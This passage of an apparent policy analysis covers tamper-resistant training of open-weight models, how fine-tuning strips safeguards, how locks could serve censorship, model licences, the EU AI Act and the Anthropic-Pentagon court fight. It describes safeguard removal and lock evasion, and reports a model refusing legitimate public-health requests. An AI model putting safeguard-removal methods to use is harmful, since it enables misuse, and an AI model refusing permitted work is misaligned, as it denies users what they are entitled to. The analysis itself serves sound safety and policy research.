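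Few developers had published anything comparable at the time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta, for instance, generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. By November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It recommended that developers consider the models others could make from the published one, for example by compressing it, editing its weights or merging it with another model.

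The standard OpenAI used in 2025 would give a different result for its newer models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI keeps these models on its own servers, where it can run filters. If it gave a customer the weights, it could no longer argue that the model would be tolerable without its safeguards.

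### A state and a lone misuser

A defence that makes an attack 100 times more expensive would raise the cost of the $200 training run to $20,000. That would deter most people acting alone. A government could easily afford it, along with hundreds of attempts, specialists to write the training data and experts to check the answers, and it would have plenty of time. No published test gives a developer good reason to believe that refusals would survive such an effort.

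Someone acting alone who wants to misuse a model may not need to remove its safeguards themselves. OpenAI's researchers note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Once one skilled person removes a safeguard and shares the result, everyone else needs only the hardware to run it. For a published model, the attack resources that matter are therefore those of the most capable person willing to share a stripped version. If weights are licensed to one government and stay secret, the attacker would instead be the government itself, one of its employees or a thief.

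States and lone misusers also gain different things from a model stripped of its refusals. A weapons laboratory may already employ people who know more than the model does, so the model's refusals on weapons may matter less there than they would for an amateur. A repressive government may lack the staff to read millions of private messages and pick out critics, and a model that no longer refuses could do much of that work. TamperBench, TamperTest and OpenAI's study don't measure this ability. Before handing weights to a state, a developer should remove the refusals from a copy and test how well it performs surveillance and persecution tasks, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking.

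## Keeping lawful adaptation possible in a tamper-resistant model

To localise a model, a ministry has to change how the model behaves. Tamper-resistant training, which makes safeguards hard to remove by further training, also makes some of these changes harder. A tamper-resistant safeguard on weapons knowledge should barely affect training in Emirati Arabic, but one on refusals could easily obstruct a ministry that wants the model to stop refusing tenancy questions.

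Tamper resistance can be useful here even if a determined attacker could defeat it. In their February paper on slowing down training, Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns deliberate attempts to defeat the protection. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on tenancy law mostly needs protection from its own mistakes.

### What protected models can still learn

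SpecDef rules out localisation altogether, and its inventors leave a version that blocks only harmful training to future work.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, describe a more selective lock called BECON. It flattens the loss on harmful examples around the released weights. If g is the gradient of that loss and ‖g‖ its length, the best small training step, of size ρ, lowers the loss by about

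ρ · ‖g‖

With ‖g‖ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, one step lowers the loss by 0.2. If BECON shrinks ‖g‖ to 0.02, the same step lowers it by only 0.002, so harmful training starts very slowly. The loss on tenancy questions has its own gradient, which can stay large. BECON also makes the harmful loss bend much more sharply in some directions than in others, which slows training further.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, on three harmless tasks with and without the lock.

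| Task | Accuracy without BECON | Accuracy with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| School mathematics | 18.2% | 16.0% |

The lock also lowered the model's score on easy science questions from 76.3% to 71.7% before any fine-tuning, though its general knowledge hardly changed.

BECON did better in a simulated fine-tuning service, where a customer submits 1,000 mathematics examples, some of them harmful. When a fifth were harmful, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 3.7% for the BECON model. The BECON model also scored higher in mathematics, at 15.4% against 10.9%. But someone who holds the weights can train for longer. The BECON model gave harmful answers 1% of the time after five passes over purely harmful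 data, and 50% of the time after 50 passes.

In the latest version of TamperBench, one defence similarly gave some protection against a careless customer but almost none against an attacker. After harmless fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues measured an average harm score of 0.26 for a Llama 3 8B chat model with the defence, which extends circuit breaking, and 0.35 for the same model without it. After malicious training, both scored 0.85. Two of the seven defences that the team applied itself were not worth using at all, because they cut the Llama models' scores on general questions from around 40% to below 10%, about the level of guessing.

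TAR's biology-protected model could still learn economics, and PATCHER's model could learn mathematics, so a model can resist some harmful training and still accept some harmless training. However, none of these experiments trained a protected model on a new language, a country's law or a different set of values. The tasks they did use are poor substitutes, because sorting news stories only means choosing among a few labels, whereas writing in a dialect changes nearly every word the model produces. Before signing, a ministry should ask the developer to train a protected and an unprotected copy on the same sample of dialect and tenancy data. Native speakers and lawyers can then compare the answers.

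### Why the scope of a lock matters

A lock tends to damage a model's performance on subjects close to the forbidden one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. Every 50 steps, they also used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text less well. Their model, which had about 1 billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical research papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

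The model's loss on the right answers to test questions, which is higher when it assigns them lower probability, rose by 4.09 on medicine, 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general subjects. Filtering alone had added 0.44 on biology, so the active suppression did little extra harm there.

A lock on making biological weapons would probably weaken a model in microbiology in the same way, but not in tenancy law. That could matter to a health ministry or a customs office that classifies chemicals, but few other bodies would notice.

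The developer can't avoid this damage by filtering out only a niche topic, because Casper and colleagues report that such filtering doesn't seem to last, though filtering out a whole domain might. Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

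Locking refusals affects far more of the changes a ministry might lawfully want. Teaching a model to answer tenancy questions it used to decline means training it to refuse less, so a lock that slows the loss of refusals may slow this too. The gate in *Gradient Immunity* gives some idea of this drawback. It sits after the model's last main layer and measures how closely the model's internal activity on each training example resembles its activity on known harmful examples. If the resemblance is too close, the gate stops that example from changing the weights in the layers before it.

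With two sets of harmful examples, the gate let every harmless example through. With a more difficult set, it let through only 79% of harmless examples for one model and 69% for the other. At those rates, a ministry with 10,000 harmless examples would lose between 2,100 and 3,100. The losses might well fall on the awkward questions it most wanted the model to answer, such as whether a landlord may evict a tenant for using drugs. The training run could finish normally without anybody noticing the losses. The developer could loosen the threshold, but then more harmful examples would get through.

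Locking political attitudes would be worse still. A disputed border, for example, comes up in history lessons, maps, news summaries and travel advice, so locking the model's view of it could interfere with almost anything the ministry trains the model on. The developer would also have to decide which attitudes to make permanent. It is much safer to lock knowledge of weapons production and control political behaviour by other means, such as hosting the model and testing its answers.

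### Adding a restriction and removing one

Refusals are easy to remove from or add to an unlocked model, as the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 and Guo and colleagues' ten-example repair showed. Adding a restriction precisely is harder, because the model may start refusing harmless questions too. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found that models that had practised their tasks in balanced proportions during pretraining were more likely to refuse too much after selective fine-tuning, though it isn't clear whether the same happens in larger models. A restriction can also be too shallow to catch disguised requests, most of which got past Huawei's. Removing a restriction is easier because it only requires getting the model to answer, without anticipating every way of asking.

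Restricting what a model knows takes much more work than lifting the restriction. Filtering a subject out properly means pretraining a new model, whereas putting it back takes some fine-tuning and the right texts.

A lock on refusals could have the unwelcome effect of favouring governments that want more censorship over those that want less. BECON trains the model towards safe replies and flattens the loss only on harmful answers, so nothing in its design should slow a customer who wants to add refusals. The published tests don't measure this. If this reasoning is right, a ministry could easily make the locked model refuse to discuss a banned book, but would struggle to stop it refusing ordinary questions about tenancy.

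### A lock works for a censor too

Whoever runs the training procedure supplies the set of forbidden examples. Nguyen and colleagues say they aim to resist harmful data in particular and "undesired target datasets in general". Tamirisa and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant safeguards will help open-weight models comply with "regulatory frameworks", and China's content rules are one such framework.

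If a developer under a censoring government replaced the weapons examples with frank accounts of the Tiananmen protests and then exported the weights, a foreign company that retrained the model on 40,000 examples, as Perplexity did to make R1 1776, might find that they had little effect. Several countries have built national models on Chinese weights, and those models could all inherit this resistance to retraining.

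Published experiments show that these methods can also target knowledge unrelated to weapons. Glarou and Jaggi made it harder to teach a model medicine. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to steer chosen knowledge into designated weights during pretraining so that the developer can delete it afterwards. One of its tests treated one language of a small bilingual model as the knowledge to remove. A government that wanted to suppress a minority's language could use the same technique to remove that language from a model for schools.

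Today's locks are probably too weak to have stopped Perplexity, which could have trained for longer and tried many settings. Rosati and colleagues concede in the February paper that methods like theirs would not stop a state, and a well-funded company is not so different. An exile newspaper with one rented graphics card would have much more trouble removing a lock. Censors would also find it harder to lock out facts than technical skills, because an operator can use retrieval to add an account of the protests to the prompt. That wouldn't help if the lock also preserved the model's habit of dismissing such accounts. The argument from symmetry therefore gets stronger as locks improve.

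One common proposal is for developers to lock only what nearly every state forbids. Almost all states have joined the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so a lock on producing them doesn't impose one country's politics on another. This works for a technical list of agents and production steps, but not for broad labels such as "terrorism" and "incitement", which nearly every state forbids but some apply to peaceful criticism. The rule also doesn't bind a developer whose own government orders it to lock something else.

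Publishing a list of the locked subjects would let buyers choose a different model if they object. The developer can name the subjects without releasing dangerous examples, but buyers then have to trust that the list is complete, and a censor could list "illegal content" without specifying what that covers.

Independent checks are more convincing. If the weights are open, outsiders can retrain copies of the model on several lawful subjects and record how much text it needs to learn each one, much as Glarou and Jaggi did for medicine. Suppose an ordinary model needs 1 million tokens to reach a set score in either tenancy law or modern Chinese history. If the suspect model needs 1.2 million for the law and 20 million for the history, something is making the history harder for it to learn. The cause could be a deliberate restriction or a large gap in the pretraining data, and the buyer would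 want to know about either.

The check has weaknesses. A lock like BECON may not show up in the model's answers, so testers have to guess which subjects to retrain, though Rager and colleagues' method of getting a model to list the topics it avoids would give them a start. They also need to vary the training settings, because a tester who used only one could mistake slow retraining for censorship or miss a real lock. In October, Rosati and colleagues rescaled an unfiltered model's weights without changing what it computes, and retraining it to the same score then took 225 steps instead of 125. Still, this is the only one of the three replies that doesn't rely on the developer's honesty, and a government buying weights from abroad could pay for it.

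### Four designs

The simplest way for a developer to allow local changes to a tamper-resistant model is to lock only a narrow subject, such as weapons production, and leave the rest of the model open to training. This suits a ministry that needs its own copy of the weights.

In the next design, the developer keeps the weights and runs the fine-tuning on the state's data. It can then use protections that a customer with the weights could switch off. *Antibody* (2026) describes one that compares the probability the model assigns to the requested answer with the probability it assigns to a refusal. Examples where the refusal is more probable have little effect on the training. The ministry's model refuses half of all tenancy questions, so at first the method might mostly ignore the examples that matter most. The developer should show the ministry which examples had little effect and let lawyers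 argue for them. The ministry should also send invented or anonymised questions, since citizens' real ones may be confidential.

A developer could also give vetted users a version without the lock. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) demonstrates this with a model of 800 million weights. The model keeps virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp in separate modules. A developer could then train one model and offer a vaccine institute the version with virology and everyone else the version without it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's weights so that only people with the key can modify them, but describes such methods as early-stage.

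Finally, the developer can place the weights in a secured environment inside the customer's country. Casper and colleagues review the more exotic ways of doing this, and none looks ready for a large model:

- Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which are specialised and may be too costly for smaller developers.
- Split deployment keeps some layers on the developer's servers. The two sides have to exchange data for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part.
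- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a model on encrypted data, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights.

The practical approach is to keep the model in an ordinary guarded data centre where the developer controls who can copy or retrain it, much as OpenAI's security terms already require.

The table matches these designs to the ministry's five requests, using the acceptable versions of the last two.

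| Request | Suitable design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Narrow lock, with the other weights open | The training may still weaken refusals |
| Legal advice | Retrieval, plus fine-tuning by the developer if the model refuses too much | Protections for refusals may block useful examples |
| Omission, with a notice | Any of the four, with a filter outside the weights | A customer with the weights can remove the notice |
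| Political line, attributed to the government | Retrieval on a model whose weights the developer controls | A customer who can edit the instructions can remove the attribution |
| Weapons, for protective work only | Vetted access on the developer's servers | Someone may leak or misuse the unlocked version |

Of the five requests, only the one for dialect gives a ministry much reason to hold the weights, and even then the ministry should try instructions first. A lock on weapons knowledge does not address the request for a political line, so the developer has to keep control of the weights in that case.

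### Leaks and dependence

An unlocked version is dangerous because a single leak could make it available to everyone. Suppose a developer gives it to 20 institutions, each with a 2% chance of losing control of it in any year. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 2% is invented, but even at 0.5% the chance would be about 39%. Modules don't remove the problem. If the developer has published the rest of the model, a thief who steals the virology module may be able to attach it and release the complete version.

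Vetted users should therefore use the unlocked version on servers the developer controls, without receiving a copy. The developer can log their requests and close an account. A thief could still break into those servers, but there would be one target to defend instead of 20.

That arrangement strengthens the other objection, that locks leave states dependent on the developer. If a lock on dangerous biology stops a health ministry from training a model on infection guidance, the ministry has to ask a foreign company to fix it, possibly during an epidemic. The company might be slow, raise its prices or go bankrupt, or its government might forbid it to help. Developer-run fine-tuning and secured hosting create the same dependence for every change to the weights, including harmless ones.

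A ministry can limit this by keeping its own training examples, glossary, legal documents and test questions in a form that works with any model. It could then adapt a different model in weeks if it had to. A narrow lock also helps, because it would never affect most ministries.

The developer also has a reason to keep the lock narrow, because a ministry will probably switch to another model if the lock keeps blocking harmless training examples. States can already download capable open-weight models that have no lock, and the developer would have no say over those models' safeguards.

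## Licence terms and governments that reject them

No technical measure yet stops a determined party from retraining a model, so developers also rely on the law. A licence lets others copy and use a model's weights under certain conditions, and a contract can set similar conditions for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Both can forbid customers from removing safeguards. Making a government comply is much harder, as the American company Anthropic found in 2026 when the Pentagon rejected two limits on its use of Anthropic's model, Claude.

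### Six licences compared

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under its own licence, which incorporates an acceptable use policy. Google's terms for Gemma 3 are similar. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 use the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and DeepSeek-R1 uses the shorter MIT License. Apertus, a state-backed model built by Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, combines Apache 2.0 with a brief use policy.

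Only Meta and Google restrict the removal of safeguards. Meta's policy bans any action taken to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A ministry that accidentally weakens the model's refusals while training it to answer tenancy questions has therefore not broken the rule, but one that trains the model to help with weapons has. It is less clear whether a ministry may deliberately stop the model refusing tenancy questions, since Meta could call those refusals a safety measure too. The ministry should get Meta's answer in writing before it starts. Google bans attempts to bypass safety filters or to push the model into a forbidden use, so teaching Gemma to answer harmless questions should be allowed.

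The other four licences let the licensee remove any safeguard. Programmers wrote the Apache and MIT licences for ordinary software, long before AI models were trained to refuse requests. OpenAI's terms for gpt-oss add only that users agree to obey applicable law, and include none of the company's red lines. The Swiss policy deals mainly with personal data. The institutes promise a regularly updated file that operators can use to filter out information people have asked to have deleted. They strongly advise using the file but do not require it.

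Limits on use still apply after further training only if the licence requires whoever modifies the model to pass them on. Google requires anyone who distributes a Gemma derivative to impose the same restrictions on its recipients. Its definition of a derivative includes a separate model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma. If a university made a dialect model that way, a ministry that adopted it would be bound by Google's list of forbidden uses. Meta requires distributors to include its licence with any derived model and to start the model's name with "Llama", which may not appeal to a government that wants a national model. Meta also withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. The Apache licence requires modifiers to keep certain notices but allows them to put their own terms on their changes.

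Meta and Google can each end their licence if the licensee breaks its terms, and the licensee must then delete the model. Google's terms also require the licensee to delete derived models. Apache's copyright licence is expressly irrevocable, though a licensee that sues over patents in the model can lose its patent licence. The MIT License has no termination clause.

All six developers disclaim responsibility for what a licensee does. Meta and the Swiss institutes also require the licensee to cover third-party claims against them over its use of the model. A public body should check whether it can lawfully promise that. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot agree to an open-ended indemnity.

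| Model | May the licensee remove safeguards? | Do limits on use pass to derived models? | Can the developer withdraw the licence? | Who answers for a modified model under the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Not intentionally | Yes | Yes, for a breach | Licensee, who also covers claims against Meta |
| Gemma 3 | Not to bypass filters or enable a forbidden use | Yes, even to imitations | Yes, for a breach | Licensee |
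| gpt-oss | Yes | No | No | Licensee |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | No | No such clause | Licensee |
| Qwen3 | Yes | No | No | Licensee |
| Apertus | Yes | No | No | Licensee, who also covers claims against the institutes |

Several developers have loosened their terms. DeepSeek's licence for V3, released in December 2024, banned military use and required anyone who modified the model to pass that ban on. R1 came out a month later without either condition. Alibaba used its own licence for the largest Qwen2.5 model before moving to Apache for Qwen3, and Google chose Apache for Gemma 4 in 2026. Competition for users is a likely reason, because a company choosing between two similar models will prefer the one with fewer conditions. A government that dislikes Meta's policy can download a model that doesn't have one.

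### When a modifier becomes the provider

A licence divides responsibility only between the developer and the licensee. A member of the public harmed by the model never agreed to the licence, so other laws determine who that person can make a claim against.

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", normally the developer. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document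 its own training data but not the developer's.

Hardly any localisation project will use a third of the computing that trained the original model. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each token takes roughly as much computing in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so a modifier would need about 4.9 trillion tokens to reach a third. Microsoft retrained R1 on about 460,000 examples. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the set totalled 0.92 billion tokens, and Microsoft would have had to train on it more than 5,000 times to become the provider.

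This rule measures how much work the modifier did, which is a poor guide to how much the model changed. A few dozen training steps can remove a model's refusals, and each of the politically opposed versions of R1 probably falls far below the threshold. The Commission calls the test indicative and acknowledges that few current modifications meet it, so it may tighten the rule later.

Smaller changes can bring duties under a separate part of the Act, which covers finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, as does anyone who adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, however little computing that takes. A ministry that let its tenancy chatbot decide who receives housing benefit would probably become a provider in this way.

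Liability for damage works similarly. A revised EU directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. A tenant who lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice would need to sue under some other law.

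### Why enforcement against a state is weak

The AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so for those uses a developer has to rely on its licence. To enforce the licence, it must first discover a breach, and neither Meta nor Google requires licensees to report how they have retrained a model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta said this broke its ban on military use, but it could not take the file back. Days later it waived the same ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

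A contract for a closed model does not necessarily let the developer see more of how the model is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the monitoring of Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied for national security work. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. The court calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

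If a developer discovers a breach, it needs a court that will hear the case. States are generally immune from suit in foreign courts over acts of government. American law makes an exception for commercial activity, but a state could argue that surveillance by its police is not commercial, even if buying the software was. A developer that won might still find no state property it could lawfully seize.

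If a US federal agency infringes an American developer's copyright, the developer can claim compensation but cannot get a court to order the agency to stop. It is also doubtful that copyright protects model weights at all, because training software, rather than a person, sets the numbers. Without copyright, a licence binds only those who accepted it, which may not include someone who got the weights from a third party.

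A government can also change the law that a licence refers to. OpenAI requires gpt-oss users to obey applicable law, which restrains a private company, but a government with a compliant parliament can legalise whatever it wants to do. The developer can then only apply commercial pressure, by refusing to supply the next version or closing an account. This works better for a hosted model than for weights the state already has. But the government may retaliate, as the US government did against Anthropic.

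### How the Pentagon came to reject Anthropic's limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, looser terms than it gave commercial customers. The department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat those bans as a security problem at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

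That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering "any lawful use" language into every departmental contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

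Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept and made two inconsistent threats. The department would either exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

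Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes. The letter was apparently narrower than his announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

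The government's case does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. Thayer filed a brief supporting the department in the appeal, and *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stresses that operations become uncertain when a vendor of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who depends on a model needs to know before an operation whether its supplier might object. The department believed that Anthropic had already raised such an objection. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an official memorandum described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports connected this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

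### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress had assigned appeals under one of the statutes to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the other designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

The statute before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The department had originally argued that Anthropic could reach into Claude through a back door after delivery. By the time of the ruling, it had dropped the main part of that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in that the government distrusted it, which the government tied to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against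 Anthropic for protected speech and should have given it a hearing first.

She also found that the government's conduct did not match its stated fear. Threatening to compel Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the product was essential, and the department kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here". Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. The wider penalties were illegal, but the Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude without breaking any of these rules.

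Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more broadly, as the chance that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. Before excluding a product, the head of the department must find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

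Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave those verbs their plainest meaning. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, gives the definitions: to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither requires a bad motive. In the majority's words, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the product and denies a function.

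The majority also relied on evidence that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. One dispute over refusals, which the government's briefs in California cited repeatedly, is weak evidence of danger. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to provide suitable access, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

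In response to the central charge, Anthropic pointed out that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority found this insufficient because the company shapes Claude's behaviour anew with every release, and the department could not keep using old systems "trapped in amber". A customer can keep today's model unchanged and know roughly what it will do, but it will eventually need a newer one, and only the developer decides how to train the new model. The court also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude separately.

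Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in the light of the words beside it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. By the majority's logic, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable is certain to manipulate the product. Anthropic's replacement would then have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her saying that Anthropic did meet the definition, which must be a slip.)

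The majority's reading has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "adversary" in the other. But it is so broad that it barely distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and retrains those refusals in new versions. Signing an "any lawful use" clause would not change either practice. The department's best reply is that a company that has refused to sign has still revealed a situation in which it might withhold its product.

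The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement between the courts. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but its view of the free speech claim contradicts hers. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which is based on timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The department acted only when the company rejected the contract term. Henderson did not address this question because she thought the statute already decided the case.

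The majority held that if the department erred by giving no advance notice, the error was harmless. Anthropic had responded to a later notice, and Hegseth had denied its request for reconsideration in June.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, but the designation stands until a court decides otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California judgment. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defence secretary Leon Panetta was among those who filed in support. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the full court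 would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, took a less drastic approach to the same problem by writing a standard clause for AI contracts. Vendors debated the first version in March. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry, predicted that it would impose "material new requirements" on anyone supplying AI to the government. That version of the clause barred AI systems from refusing requests because of their vendors' discretionary policies, but it did not require vendors to retrain models or alter their weights.

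Those two provisions can conflict. If a filter or an instruction causes the refusal, the vendor can remove it in minutes. If the refusal comes from post-training, the vendor has to retrain the model or supply a different version, as Anthropic in effect did with Claude Gov. A vendor could therefore breach the first provision and rely on the second to avoid fixing the breach.

GSA revised the draft in June after complaints from industry, and vendors complained again. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from an association of government contractors, objected that the clause still departed from common commercial practice and that it was unclear when a model had "processed" government data. By then the clause's title had changed from referring to safeguarding AI systems to referring to safeguarding data within language models.

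The final clause took effect on 19 October and seems to have dropped the ban on refusals. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the new provisions at length and reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Neither that article nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists any rule against refusals. This evidence is indirect, so a vendor whose model refuses some government requests should check the clause itself.

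In place of the old principles, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to respond to factual questions, prioritise accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The contractor's duty now covers training in general terms, but it requires only reasonable efforts, and neither account describes a right for an agency to demand altered weights or retrain the model itself. A vendor could still argue that refusing to help make a nerve agent has nothing to do with accuracy.

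The clause gives the government several ways to respond when a model changes:

- The contractor must report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same deadline applies to changes that materially increase bias or make the model's answers worse or less truthful.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and anything else it chooses.
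- It may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

The seven-day notice is the most useful term in the clause for a buyer concerned about safety, because an update can weaken refusals without anyone noticing. But a contractor that doesn't compare refusals before and after an update won't know that it has something to report, and the parties could disagree about what counts as "material".

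The clause takes precedence over a vendor's own terms of service or policies when they conflict, according to Wiley. It overrides a vendor's ban on surveillance only if something in the clause or the rest of the contract entitles the agency to that use.

GSA does not require contractors to pass on requirements about foreign control for a model whose makers have published its weights, code and training data. This exemption does not cover models with only their weights published, which include most of the Chinese models that other countries have adapted.

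### The right to use and the right to retrain

The Pentagon demanded a right to "all lawful uses" of Claude, a term that mentions neither weights nor retraining. Getting that term would have removed Anthropic's contractual objection to mass surveillance, but it would not have made a model trained to refuse such work do it. The health agency, for example, was a legitimate customer, and the model still refused some of its requests. With Claude Gov, by contrast, the contract forbade two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

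Meta's open-weight licence lets a ministry retrain Llama extensively but prohibits some uses. The Pentagon's preferred terms, by contrast, would allow every lawful use of Anthropic's model, which only Anthropic can retrain.

| Arrangement | Right to use | Right to retrain | Who controls the model's refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 licence | All but the uses Meta bans | Yes, but not to remove safety measures | Licensee, in practice |
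| gpt-oss licence | Any lawful use | Yes | Licensee |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | All but the uses Anthropic bans | None in the usage policy | Anthropic |
| "All lawful uses" term | Any lawful use | None in the term itself | Anthropic |

A developer that grants a broad right of use but keeps the weights therefore has more control than the wording suggests. It can still train the model to refuse to help with persecution, but it should tell the customer that it does. A government that has paid for "any lawful use" will reasonably suspect bad faith if the model refuses requests without explanation. The D.C. Circuit has shown that a court may count even openly declared refusals as a security risk.

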